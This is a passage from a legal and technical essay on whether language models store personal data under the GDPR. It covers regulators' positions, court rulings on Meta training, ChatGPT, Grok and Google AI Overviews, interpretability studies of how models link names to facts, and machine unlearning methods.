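Denmark's authority had reached the same conclusion in October 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and aggregated figures. That comparison holds only if the model has kept nothing but aggregates, so it assumes the point in dispute.

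### The argument from tokens

The Hamburg authority based its view on how language models split text into tokens. In its example sentence, "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), the name becomes four tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The authority argued that the model does not store the name, only relations between tokens, such as how much more often "Mü" is followed by "ller" than by "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. In the authority's view, these relations reflect the German language and reveal nothing about a woman called Mia Müller. It concluded that training turns personal data into abstract mathematics that no longer refers to anyone, and that whatever the model writes is new text.

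The regulator's argument about fragments would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data. Such a file stores a name only as numbers that stand for characters, such as 77, 105 and 97 for "Mia". None of these numbers relates to a person on its own, but a file full of them can be a medical record. A list of token numbers also converts back into the exact sentence it came from, so cutting text into tokens removes no information. David Rosenthal makes a similar point about a JPEG scan of someone's CV in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), published by the Swiss law firm VISCHER.

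The authority could reply that a file stores its numbers in order, while a model stores only general relations between them. It said something similar about encryption, arguing that no key can restore a model's training data the way a key completely restores an encrypted text. This argument is much better, and it is correct for the training data as a whole, since models are far too small to hold all of it.

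The regulator's argument can still fail for a particular passage, because a model predicts "ller" from all the text that comes before it, not just from "Mü". A model can memorise a web page that gives somebody's name and telephone number, just as Llama 3.1 70B memorised most of the first *Harry Potter* novel.

The authority also wrote, wrongly, that what a model has learned is held in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, the embedding table has about 128,000 tokens with 8,192 numbers each, or roughly one billion of the model's 70 billion weights. Most of the other weights belong to the layers that compute a token's meaning in context. VISCHER objects that information is spread across the embeddings and these layers, and that the authority considered only the embeddings.

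### Extraction and the means of identification

The authority knew that researchers had extracted personal data from models, but it doubted that this made the models personal data. It gave two reasons, both drawn from rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

One requirement was that information must "relate to" a person. The Court had found personal data in internet addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and codes that record a user's advertising preferences. According to the authority, all of these point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, whereas the fragment "ller" points to no one. It therefore saw no need to ask whether anyone has the means to identify people from a model.

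The Hamburg authority's own example of a library card undermines its view. The digits on the card identify nobody by themselves, but the authority accepted that they are personal data for anyone who can look them up in the library's database. A model's weights may likewise identify nobody until someone adds a prompt. The EU Court of Justice has also defined the term broadly, writing in a case about exam answers that personal data "potentially encompasses all kinds of information".

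The authority's other reason was the effort needed to extract personal data. In a 2016 ruling on internet addresses, the Court held that a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate time, money and labour. The authority argued that extraction requires expertise and that developers respond to each attack with new safeguards. To tell memorised text from invented text, an attacker also needs the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. The authority mentioned one attack that had cost only $200, but said this figure excluded the researchers' time and skill and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. It added that bypassing safeguards might be a crime in Germany.

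This confuses proving memorisation with identifying a person. A researcher needs the training data to prove that a model memorised a telephone number, but someone can call the number to harass its owner without that proof. Some personal data comes out without any attack. Rosenthal points out that GPT-4o gives Donald Trump's date of birth to anyone who asks. The criminal-law argument is also weak for open-weight models, because people who run Llama on their own computers have no access controls to break.

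The effort needed to extract personal data depends on the model and the person, so the argument that extraction takes too much effort cannot support a rule that no language model stores personal data. The argument is more convincing for someone whose details appeared once on an obscure website.

### The critics' alternatives

Three researchers at the University of Tübingen, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, gave four replies to the Hamburg and Danish authorities:

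- The GDPR applies whatever format the information is in.
- Unlike a statistical report, a model can answer a question about a named person.
- Information doesn't have to be accurate to be personal data.
- Experiments show that models store facts about people, because researchers can find and edit them.

For the last point they used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". They then changed some of the weights so that the same prompt produced "Macron". Since the prompt was identical, the difference must have come from the weights. When they asked about the president in another way, the model still answered "Trump", so the edit had not removed the fact completely.

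This is good evidence against the claim that models store no personal data at all, but it is weak evidence about ordinary people because few names appear in the training data more often than Trump's. The researchers chose a president to avoid exposing a less well-known person.

Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, drew a narrower conclusion in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner. She argues that publicly available general-purpose models are personal data, because someone is highly likely or even certain to identify some of the people in their training data. But she accepts that a model can be anonymous even if researchers can extract personal data from it, provided that nobody is reasonably likely to do so in practice. For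 example, a messaging app that uses a model only to transcribe voice messages is much less likely to reveal training data than a public chatbot.

The Hamburg authority noted that only researchers make the effort to attack models, and took this as a sign that the effort is disproportionate. Pesch replies that researchers attack public models constantly and successfully, so identification is likely. The GDPR's wording supports Pesch, because it takes into account the means that the organisation "or another person" is reasonably likely to use, and makes no exception for researchers.

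Some practising lawyers sided with the authority, including Flemming Moos, who published an article with the same conclusion at almost the same time. Rosenthal did not side with it, although he shares its worry about treating every model as personal data. He warns that people could then acquire legal duties merely by having a model on their computer, which many do without knowing it.

He argues that the same model can contain personal data for one user and none for another. He compares the model to a vault and the prompt to its key. A company that uses a model only to summarise documents it supplies has no reason to ask about strangers, so for that company the model contains no personal data. But the same model can contain personal data for the operator of a public chatbot, who must expect questions about public figures.

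Rosenthal also separates what a model has stored from what it makes up. He asked GPT-4o in German for the birthday of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, at three randomness settings, and got October 9, October 14 and October 3, 1987. When he asked about "Maximilian Schrems", the answer was fairly consistently October 11. He concluded that the weights link "Max Schrems" to a month and year but not to a day, and link "Maximilian Schrems" to a day. He reports only one answer for each of the three settings, which is thin evidence. But the method is sensible, because an answer that changes whenever the question changes slightly is probably made up.

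Rosenthal's approach is weaker where he suggests that chatbot operators could assume, until shown otherwise, that nobody will ask about private individuals. People often look up tenants, job applicants and people they are dating. Even the Hamburg authority's practical examples included a person who types their own name into a company's chatbot and gets false information.

### The European test for an anonymous model

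In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority, Meta's main supervisor in the EU, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common European position. The Board, which brings together the national authorities, answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or that a user could obtain such data by asking questions, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* notes that accidental leaks therefore count as well as deliberate attacks.

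The Board thus replaced a general claim about language models with a case-by-case assessment. A developer that calls its model anonymous has to support this with evidence about the model, such as how it chose and cleaned the training data, what it did to limit memorisation and how well the model resisted known attacks. The assessment also depends on who has access to the model. A model that ten employees use behind a company firewall may count as anonymous, but it might not if the company published the weights.

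The opinion does not quantify "insignificant", and a small risk per question can add up. If a chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and one answer in ten million reveals a private telephone number from the training data, it discloses ten numbers a day. Nolte and colleagues call the test "a very high bar to clear" and read the opinion as implying that most models are personal data. The Board did not go that far. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, it said that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, but not how many of them are.

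The EDPB's opinion partly agrees with Hamburg's third thesis. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the breach should not affect later use that involves no personal data. Hamburg had assumed that every language model is anonymous. Under the opinion, somebody has to show that a particular model is anonymous, and if nobody can, the unlawful training may also make it unlawful to use the model.

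### The Cologne hearing

The Hamburg authority may since have abandoned its view. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, starting on May 27. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block the training, and the court heard the case on May 22. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) reports that the head of the Hamburg authority told the court he no longer held the opinion that language models are not personal data.

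She relies on two unnamed people who attended. One was involved in the case on the consumer organisation's side, and she describes the other as an independent observer. Their accounts agreed, but no public record of the hearing confirms them. The official minutes of the six-hour session are three pages long and, according to Pesch, record that the authority made a statement but not what it said. The law firm Taylor Wessing also had someone at the hearing. Its *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) lists several of the authority's objections to Meta's plan, for example that posts visible only after logging in are not really public, but does not mention any change in the authority's view of models.

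The authority's advice to the public is consistent with Pesch's report but does not prove it. In June 2024, a month before the discussion paper, HmbBfDI's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) warned users that training a language model on their data "cannot simply be reversed". That is compatible with the paper, since a text can influence a model without being stored in it. After the hearing, HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), published on May 27, used stronger wording, telling users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that no personal data remains in them, but the notice does not mention or withdraw the discussion paper.

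### Why the court allowed Meta's training

The court rejected the consumer organisation's application on May 23, but it did not adopt Hamburg's original view. Meta accepted that the posts contained personal data and argued that it had a legitimate interest in using them. The GDPR allows processing without consent if the processing is necessary for a legitimate interest and the interests of the people affected do not outweigh that interest.

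On the contents of models, the court took a middle position. It noted that AI systems are not a "data archive" and usually consist only of parameters for calculating probabilities. It also recognised a legally relevant risk that a model would remember personal data and reveal it. This risk counted against Meta, but the court found that other considerations outweighed it:

- The posts were already public, and people could find them through search engines.
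- Meta had removed some identifying details, such as credit card numbers, from the training data.
- Users had about six weeks to object or to make their posts private.
- Information that appeared only once would probably get lost in the mass of data.

The last of these is true on average but not always, as the one-off training images that researchers extracted from Google's Imagen show.

The court admitted that its reasoning worked less well for some people. Someone who appears in a friend's photograph can't object to Meta's use of it, and nobody can easily delete data from a trained model. Meta answered that it would leave deleted posts out of future training, so the information would gradually disappear from later models. This doesn't affect versions of Llama that people have already downloaded.

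Sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, was the hardest problem. The GDPR generally prohibits processing it, and having a legitimate interest does not lift the prohibition. The court held that when a company collects such data without targeting it, the prohibition applies only once the affected person asks for its removal. The court took this idea from a ruling on search engines. Pesch finds this part of the judgment the most irritating, and objects that the court never mentioned Llama, a general-purpose model that others can use for almost anything, including choosing between job applicants.

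In these urgent proceedings, the court only had to decide what was more likely than not, and it left open a referral to the Court of Justice in a full trial. The Hamburg authority had planned emergency measures of its own against Meta but dropped them after the ruling to keep the European position consistent. Meta began training on May 27.

### Personal data for some and not for others

A September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice affects this debate, although the case did not involve AI. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the list matching codes to names. The Court held that coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments were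 personal data for the agency, but they might not be for a recipient with no reasonable way of identifying who wrote them.

The ruling supports Rosenthal's view that whether a model contains personal data depends on who holds it. It gives little support to the Hamburg paper, in which the authority argued that language models contain no personal data for anyone and that the available means of identification were irrelevant. The comparison with Deloitte is also limited, because Deloitte could not get the list of names, whereas anyone with access to a chatbot can type a question. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices can therefore rely on the ruling more easily than a developer that publishes a model's weights.

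In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient has such means. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the change. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged them to reject it, arguing that it went far beyond a technical amendment.

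The package would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, and would make a limited exception for sensitive data that gets into training despite precautions. A developer that finds such data in its training set or model would have to remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs. The Commission therefore assumed in this part of its proposal that a trained model can contain personal data.

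## The claim that outputs are merely statistical, in disputes over false statements about people

In a complaint against OpenAI, the Vienna privacy organisation noyb (2025) quotes the company's warning that ChatGPT can be wrong about real people because of "the probabilistic nature of machine learning". The warning is correct, but companies can also use the same point as a defence. Under data protection law, they can argue that a false answer is not an inaccurate record of a person, because a model that predicts words keeps no records. In defamation law, they can argue that readers can't take a string of probable words for a statement of fact, and that a company is not at fault for words that no employee wrote or could have checked. The Hamburg regulator's argument from tokens and OpenAI's account of its models in Munich use a similar premise, but the disputes here concern what a model got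 wrong rather than what it reproduced.

### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a person. Ruschemeier's *Generative AI and Data Protection* identifies the person as Max Schrems, the campaigner who founded noyb. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* also quotes the company's argument that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

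The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. OpenAI's answer concerned what its engineers could do, and left open whether the weights linked Schrems to a wrong date or ChatGPT guessed because they linked him to no date. Rosenthal's small test of GPT-4o on Schrems's birthday suggested a mixture of the two.

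The second complaint, which noyb filed with Norway's authority in March 2025, concerned a much more serious false statement. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and trying to murder the third. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim, where the story was set, and has three sons.

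The complaint does not establish where the correct details came from. Suppose an invented story would name the right town for one Norwegian in 25, roughly Trondheim's share of the population, and the right number of sons for one father in 40. Both details would be right for about one man in 1,000. This is weaker evidence that the model had stored something about Holmen than it seems, because many people look themselves up. If 100,000 fathers asked the model about themselves, about 100 would get both details right by chance. Those men would also have more reason to complain than men whose false stories contained nothing true.

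The complaint reports only one conversation. A better test would ask the same version of the model the question many times, with web search off, and then do the same with made-up Norwegian names. If Trondheim and three sons kept coming up for Holmen but rarely for the made-up names, the model would hold information about him.

The accuracy rule may apply whatever the result of such a test. Ruschemeier points out that a model's output can contain information about people who were not in its training data. ChatGPT's answer named and described Holmen, so it was personal data even if the weights held nothing about him. The Hamburg regulator had also accepted that people can use their rights against a chatbot's output. The statistical account therefore matters mainly to the remedy. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gives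 accurate results about Holmen. If the model had stored no murder story, that training would have no false entry to correct, and the useful change would be to train the model to respond that it has no information about him.

noyb also overreached when it read OpenAI's warning as an admission that its models cannot comply with the accuracy rule. The rule demands reasonable steps, and a company can take those and still warn users that some answers will be wrong. But the warning is no substitute for the steps. In noyb's *AI hallucinations*, the organisation's lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli objects that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away", and that companies can't just hide false information from users while still processing it internally.

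OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved with online search. ChatGPT no longer tells the murder story when someone asks about Holmen. That helps him, but a chatbot that looks a person up on the web can answer correctly without any change to its weights. A later section on erasure covers whether the law requires more than a correct answer.

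### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia over an accusation that ChatGPT had made to a single journalist. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), the journalist, Frederick Riehl, pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT on May 3, 2023, and got an accurate summary. The complaint came from a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general.

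In a new conversation, Riehl pasted only the document's web address. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access and answered that it couldn't open the document. When he entered the address again, the model described an invented case about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. On his next attempt, it named Walters as the defendant.

Walters had never been the treasurer, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. But the model probably did not produce his name at random, because he was a spokesman for the foundation, whose initials appeared in the web address. The weights may well have linked him to the group, and the model may have filled in the rest with allegations common in legal complaints.

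OpenAI's expert, Jules White, explained that such models generate text "by predicting what words will come next", and that a developer can't feasibly monitor the accuracy of every answer. This mattered to the question of fault because a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI argued that nobody at the company had known about the answer. In footnotes, it also suggested that a computer's output could hardly ever meet the test for malice, and that faulty software output is not a publication under Georgia law. Those two points depend most heavily on the idea that a machine produced the words, and OpenAI told the court that it didn't need to decide either one.

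Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, on what Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes as three independent grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen OpenAI's warnings, he knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data.
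- Walters had not shown fault, whether malice or ordinary negligence.
- He had conceded that he suffered no actual harm, and he had not asked for the retraction that Georgia law requires before a claim for punitive damages.

None of this required a finding about what the model contained. Cason came closest when she considered fault, relying on White's evidence, uncontested by Walters, that OpenAI had made great efforts to reduce such errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would invent things. Cason replied that this would make the company liable for any mistaken output, "no matter the care it took", as the law professor Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. That reasoning rests only on the fact that careful developers can't prevent every error. It would apply equally if the weights had held a false entry about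 Walters that nobody at OpenAI knew of.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to learn much from, but he notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. The ruling doesn't hold that disclaimers alone are enough. Cason described "a reasonable user like Riehl", who had the real legal complaint in front of him and found out within about 90 minutes that the story was false. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant has no such document and may believe the answer.

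OpenAI also stressed that Riehl and Walters had each retyped the same prompts the next day and failed to reproduce the error. Since ChatGPT picks tokens at random, two failures prove little. If the error came up in one conversation out of ten, both attempts would fail to reproduce it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

### Grok, Google and the German courts

A German court can prohibit a false statement without finding anyone at fault, so it helps a defendant much less there to argue that no employee knew about the statement. In August 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, with the remark that a high share of its money came from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

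On September 23 the city's regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), banned the statement in an urgent order without a hearing. It held that xAI had to substantiate the claim, and xAI submitted nothing on the point. The judges therefore treated the claim as false for the proceedings and did not look into Campact's finances.

The judges dealt only briefly with the fact that an AI had written the post. They saw no reason to think that users of X would discount a statement on that ground. In their view, readers would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok presented them as fact-based, and xAI had made the statements its own by publishing them on Grok's account. Their reasoning depended on what readers would understand and who had published the post, not on how Grok generated it.

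In a ruling of May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026) examined similar arguments at length. Two related Munich publishing companies had sought an urgent injunction over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to companies they had nothing to do with. Its first listed source, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publishers.

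Google argued that it was only running a search engine, which displays other people's information automatically, and that users know they can't blindly trust text from an AI. The court rejected both arguments. The overview had its own wording and structure, and it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with the pages it summarised. The court also said that readers' ability to check a statement doesn't normally free its publisher from liability, and that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

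The court granted most of the injunction. Its decision provides no evidence about what a model stores, because the system had fetched web pages to write its answer and may have created the false connection while combining them. The publishers could not have used the GDPR's accuracy rule, which protects only living people.

So far, the claim that outputs are merely statistical has mattered less in defamation cases than the attention it gets would suggest. Google and xAI would have lost their cases even if the claim were true, and OpenAI would still have won in Georgia if its model had stored a detailed file on Walters. The claim matters more for complaints like noyb's, because a regulator that orders a correction has to know whether the model contains anything to correct.

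### How models link names to facts

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues investigated this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using older models such as GPT-2 XL whose internal activity they could record and change. They gave the model a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activity as it predicted "Seattle". Next they ran it again with random noise added to the name, which spoiled the prediction. During these noisy runs, they restored the original activity one location at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the last token of the name tended to bring "Seattle" back. By changing weights in those layers, they could make a model produce text that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

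This seemed to show where a model keeps a fact. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that the location test did not predict where edits would work. Changing weights in other layers could replace a fact just as well. Nolte and colleagues used a later tool by Meng's group to edit the president's name, and the edit only partly worked. These studies are good evidence that weights link names to facts, but they give little support to the idea that each fact has its own place where an engineer could look it up and delete it.

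Later research has focused on how a model distinguishes names it recognizes from names it doesn't. Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, called features, that are easier to interpret. They gave the models the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether each model could state correct facts about them.

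Some features were active mainly for names the model had learned about, and others mainly for names it hadn't, across all four categories. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chatbot version refused questions about names it had learned about. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about names it hadn't learned about.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the model, used it to map how features influenced one another on a given prompt, and tested the map by changing those features in the real model. Features associated with being unable to answer were active by default. When the prompt asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names suppressed them,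 and the model answered. It declined to answer the same question about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, but when the researchers switched on the features for known names, it said that he played chess.

The mechanism also failed without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Recognising his name had apparently suppressed the refusal, even though the model could not supply a correct title. This kind of error could explain a false statement about a person about whom a model has learned only a little, as may have been true of GPT-3.5 and Walters. But nobody has examined the models in Walters's or Holmen's case in this way.

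The Anthropic researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, their maps covered a fraction of what the model was doing, and they needed hours to understand the map for a short prompt. Ferrando's group tested celebrities and cultural works, not private individuals. The two studies identify a mechanism that affects some answers about some names, but they don't explain most of the models' behaviour.

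### What the word "merely" adds

Models sample their answers from probabilities, and those probabilities can depend on information about a particular person. So a company that describes its outputs as statistical has not shown that they are *merely* statistical, which the legal argument requires.

A birth year illustrates this. If a model knows only that a man is an adult, it might spread its guesses evenly over 60 years and be right one time in 60. If it gives the correct year nine times in ten, his name has raised the probability of that year from 1/60 to 0.9, a factor of 54. In the units of information theory, that is

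log₂ 54 ≈ 5.8 bits

of information about him. The software still picks the answer at random, but from a list that his name has changed.

The same reasoning separates two kinds of false answer. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong year for a man nine times in ten, but not for people with similar names. Its weights then link him to a false date, much as a wrong entry in a file would. If it instead gives a different year every time, the weights contain no date for him and the answers are guesses. The statistical defence holds for the guesses, because there is no inaccurate record, but not for the stable error. A company can object that even a stable error is spread over many weights that also do other things, unlike an entry in a file. That helps explain why correction is difficult, but it is a weak reason to say there is no information, because the GDPR applies whatever format the information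 is in.

Complainants can make the opposite mistake by treating every false answer as a false record. Holmen's case is probably an example, since training data is unlikely to contain a murder that never happened, although the model could have mixed him up with a real case. The case of a court reporter whom ChatGPT described as a criminal, which heise online also mentions, is different because the chatbot had confused him with the people he wrote about and wrongly connected his name to real crimes.

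Stable errors could also matter in defamation cases. OpenAI could say that it didn't know about the answer concerning Walters, because he hadn't reported it before he sued. A company can't claim ignorance once it learns that its chatbot repeatedly accuses someone of the same invented crime and leaves the problem uncorrected.

### Using the inside of a model as evidence

The tools for examining a model directly are not ready to prove that it stores a falsehood about a claimant. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could improve AI safety within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google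 DeepMind's interpretability team had also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one and says that the outputs of earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". A judge can read a sentence much more easily than a map of features, but the sentence is written by another trained model and can be wrong, and the judge is more likely to believe it when it is. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but according to Lindsey they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A court should be at least as careful before it accepts such a translation as proof that a model holds a false belief about someone.

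These methods are better at showing that a link exists than that it doesn't. If suppressing a feature tied to a person's name removes a repeated false accusation but leaves answers about other people unchanged, that is evidence of a stored link. If researchers find no such feature, the tool may have missed one. OpenAI therefore could not use a failed search to prove that its model held nothing about Holmen.

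Asking the model repeatedly about the person, and about similar names for comparison, is cheaper and easier to explain to a judge. This requires the version of the model that gave the false answer, with web search switched off. By the time noyb filed its complaint, OpenAI had released a new model that searched the web.

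## What unlearning methods remove from a model and what they leave

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. Researchers have published unlearning methods for about ten years, often citing the right to erasure in privacy law, though OpenAI told the Munich court that current research offers no way to make a model "unlearn" a particular text. If a model's weights link a man to a false date of birth, a regulator who wants that link gone needs to know whether any of these methods can remove it.

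### Exact and approximate unlearning

The surest way to remove a record is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, defined unlearning by comparison with such a model. Training involves chance, for example in the order in which the program reads the data, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The definition therefore compares how likely each procedure is to produce any given model. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the data, *x* the record and *U* the unlearning procedure. Exact unlearning requires that, for every set *T* of possible models,

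P(U(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) = P(A(D without x) ∈ T)

The chance of getting any given kind of model must be the same whether the developer trained on the record and then unlearned it or never used it.

So nobody can confirm a deletion just by comparing weights. Two models trained on the same data may have different weights, and Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the weights can also be the same when the data differ, so the evidence has to come from the procedure the developer followed.

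Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the requirement by letting the two probabilities differ by a limited factor:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model ∈ T) / P(retrained model ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

If ε is 0, the probabilities must be equal, as in exact unlearning. If ε is 0.1, they can differ by about 10%. If ε is 3, they can differ by a factor of about 20, which is a very weak guarantee. A looser version adds a small allowance, δ, for cases where the bound fails. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still uses a definition of this kind.

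A model's weights can be nearly equal to those of a retrained model and still show that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple model with a separate weight for each record, which stays at zero unless the record was in the training data. Shrinking that weight to almost zero doesn't hide the record, because any value other than zero still shows that it was there. Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for simple linear models. For language models, according to *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), approximate methods give no formal guarantee, and researchers usually judge them only by experiment.

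### Training in separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues also developed SISA training, which reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each, with no information passing between the models. Software then combines their outputs, for example by majority vote.

Suppose a developer splits a million records into ten equal shards, trains a separate model on each, and is then asked to delete one record. Nine of the models were not trained on that record, so the developer retrains only the tenth, on its remaining 99,999 records. This takes about a tenth of the work of retraining the whole system, and the result meets the definition of exact unlearning. The developer can save more time by keeping copies of each model during training and restarting from the last copy made before the record was used.

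Sharding saves less retraining as requests accumulate. If ten requests arrive together and fall into shards at random, the developer has to retrain an average of about 6.5 of the ten models (10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)).

Accuracy can also fall, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards, SISA made unlearning 4.63 times faster on a simple task involving purchase records and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it made unlearning only 1.36 times faster and lowered accuracy by 19.45 points, although starting from models already trained on other data reduced that loss considerably.

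Developers of large language models rarely use this approach. It has to be in place before training starts, so nobody can apply it to a finished model such as Llama 3 405B, as Bogen and colleagues note. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey, using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but leaves the developer with more models to train and maintain. A chatbot built this way would have to run all of them for every answer. Web text also contains many duplicates, so a widely copied article about someone could end up in every shard.

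### Methods that adjust a finished model

Approximate methods train the finished model a little further, which is much faster than retraining. In rough timings on small image classifiers, *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports that retraining took 701 seconds on one data set, while the approximate methods took between about 8 and 60 seconds.

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training shifts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Gradient ascent does the same calculation on the text the model should forget, known as the forget set, but shifts the weights the opposite way. Repeating this makes the text less and less probable.

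Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, however. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that the steps can stay just as large after the model has stopped predicting the text. In the paper's tests, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. Developers therefore usually combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, text that the model should still handle well.

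Negative preference optimisation, the method that Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed, makes the steps shrink. It compares the probability that the model now gives a passage with the probability that it gave before unlearning. If *r* is the first divided by the second, the program minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. Compared with gradient ascent, this multiplies the push on each passage by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start *r* is 1, so the push is the same. With β set to 1, once a passage has become a hundred times less probable, the push falls to about 2% of what gradient ascent would apply. This slows the collapse a great deal.

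Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's internal activity directly. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers that later layers use. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity that RMU minimises, which in simplified notation is

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + β × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

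Here *h* is the activity at a chosen layer, *h₀* is the original model's activity at the same layer, *u* is a random direction and *c* sets its size. The left-hand term trains the model to produce meaningless activity on text about the unwanted subject, so the later layers receive no useful information. The right-hand term keeps its activity on other text the same. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU can lower scores on questions about dangerous biology without greatly reducing general knowledge, but that its changes to the weights are hard to interpret.

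These methods remain standard, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tests all of them as representative. The methods train a model to respond differently to certain texts without identifying and erasing whatever in the weights encodes the information, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the information is gone.

### How researchers measure forgetting

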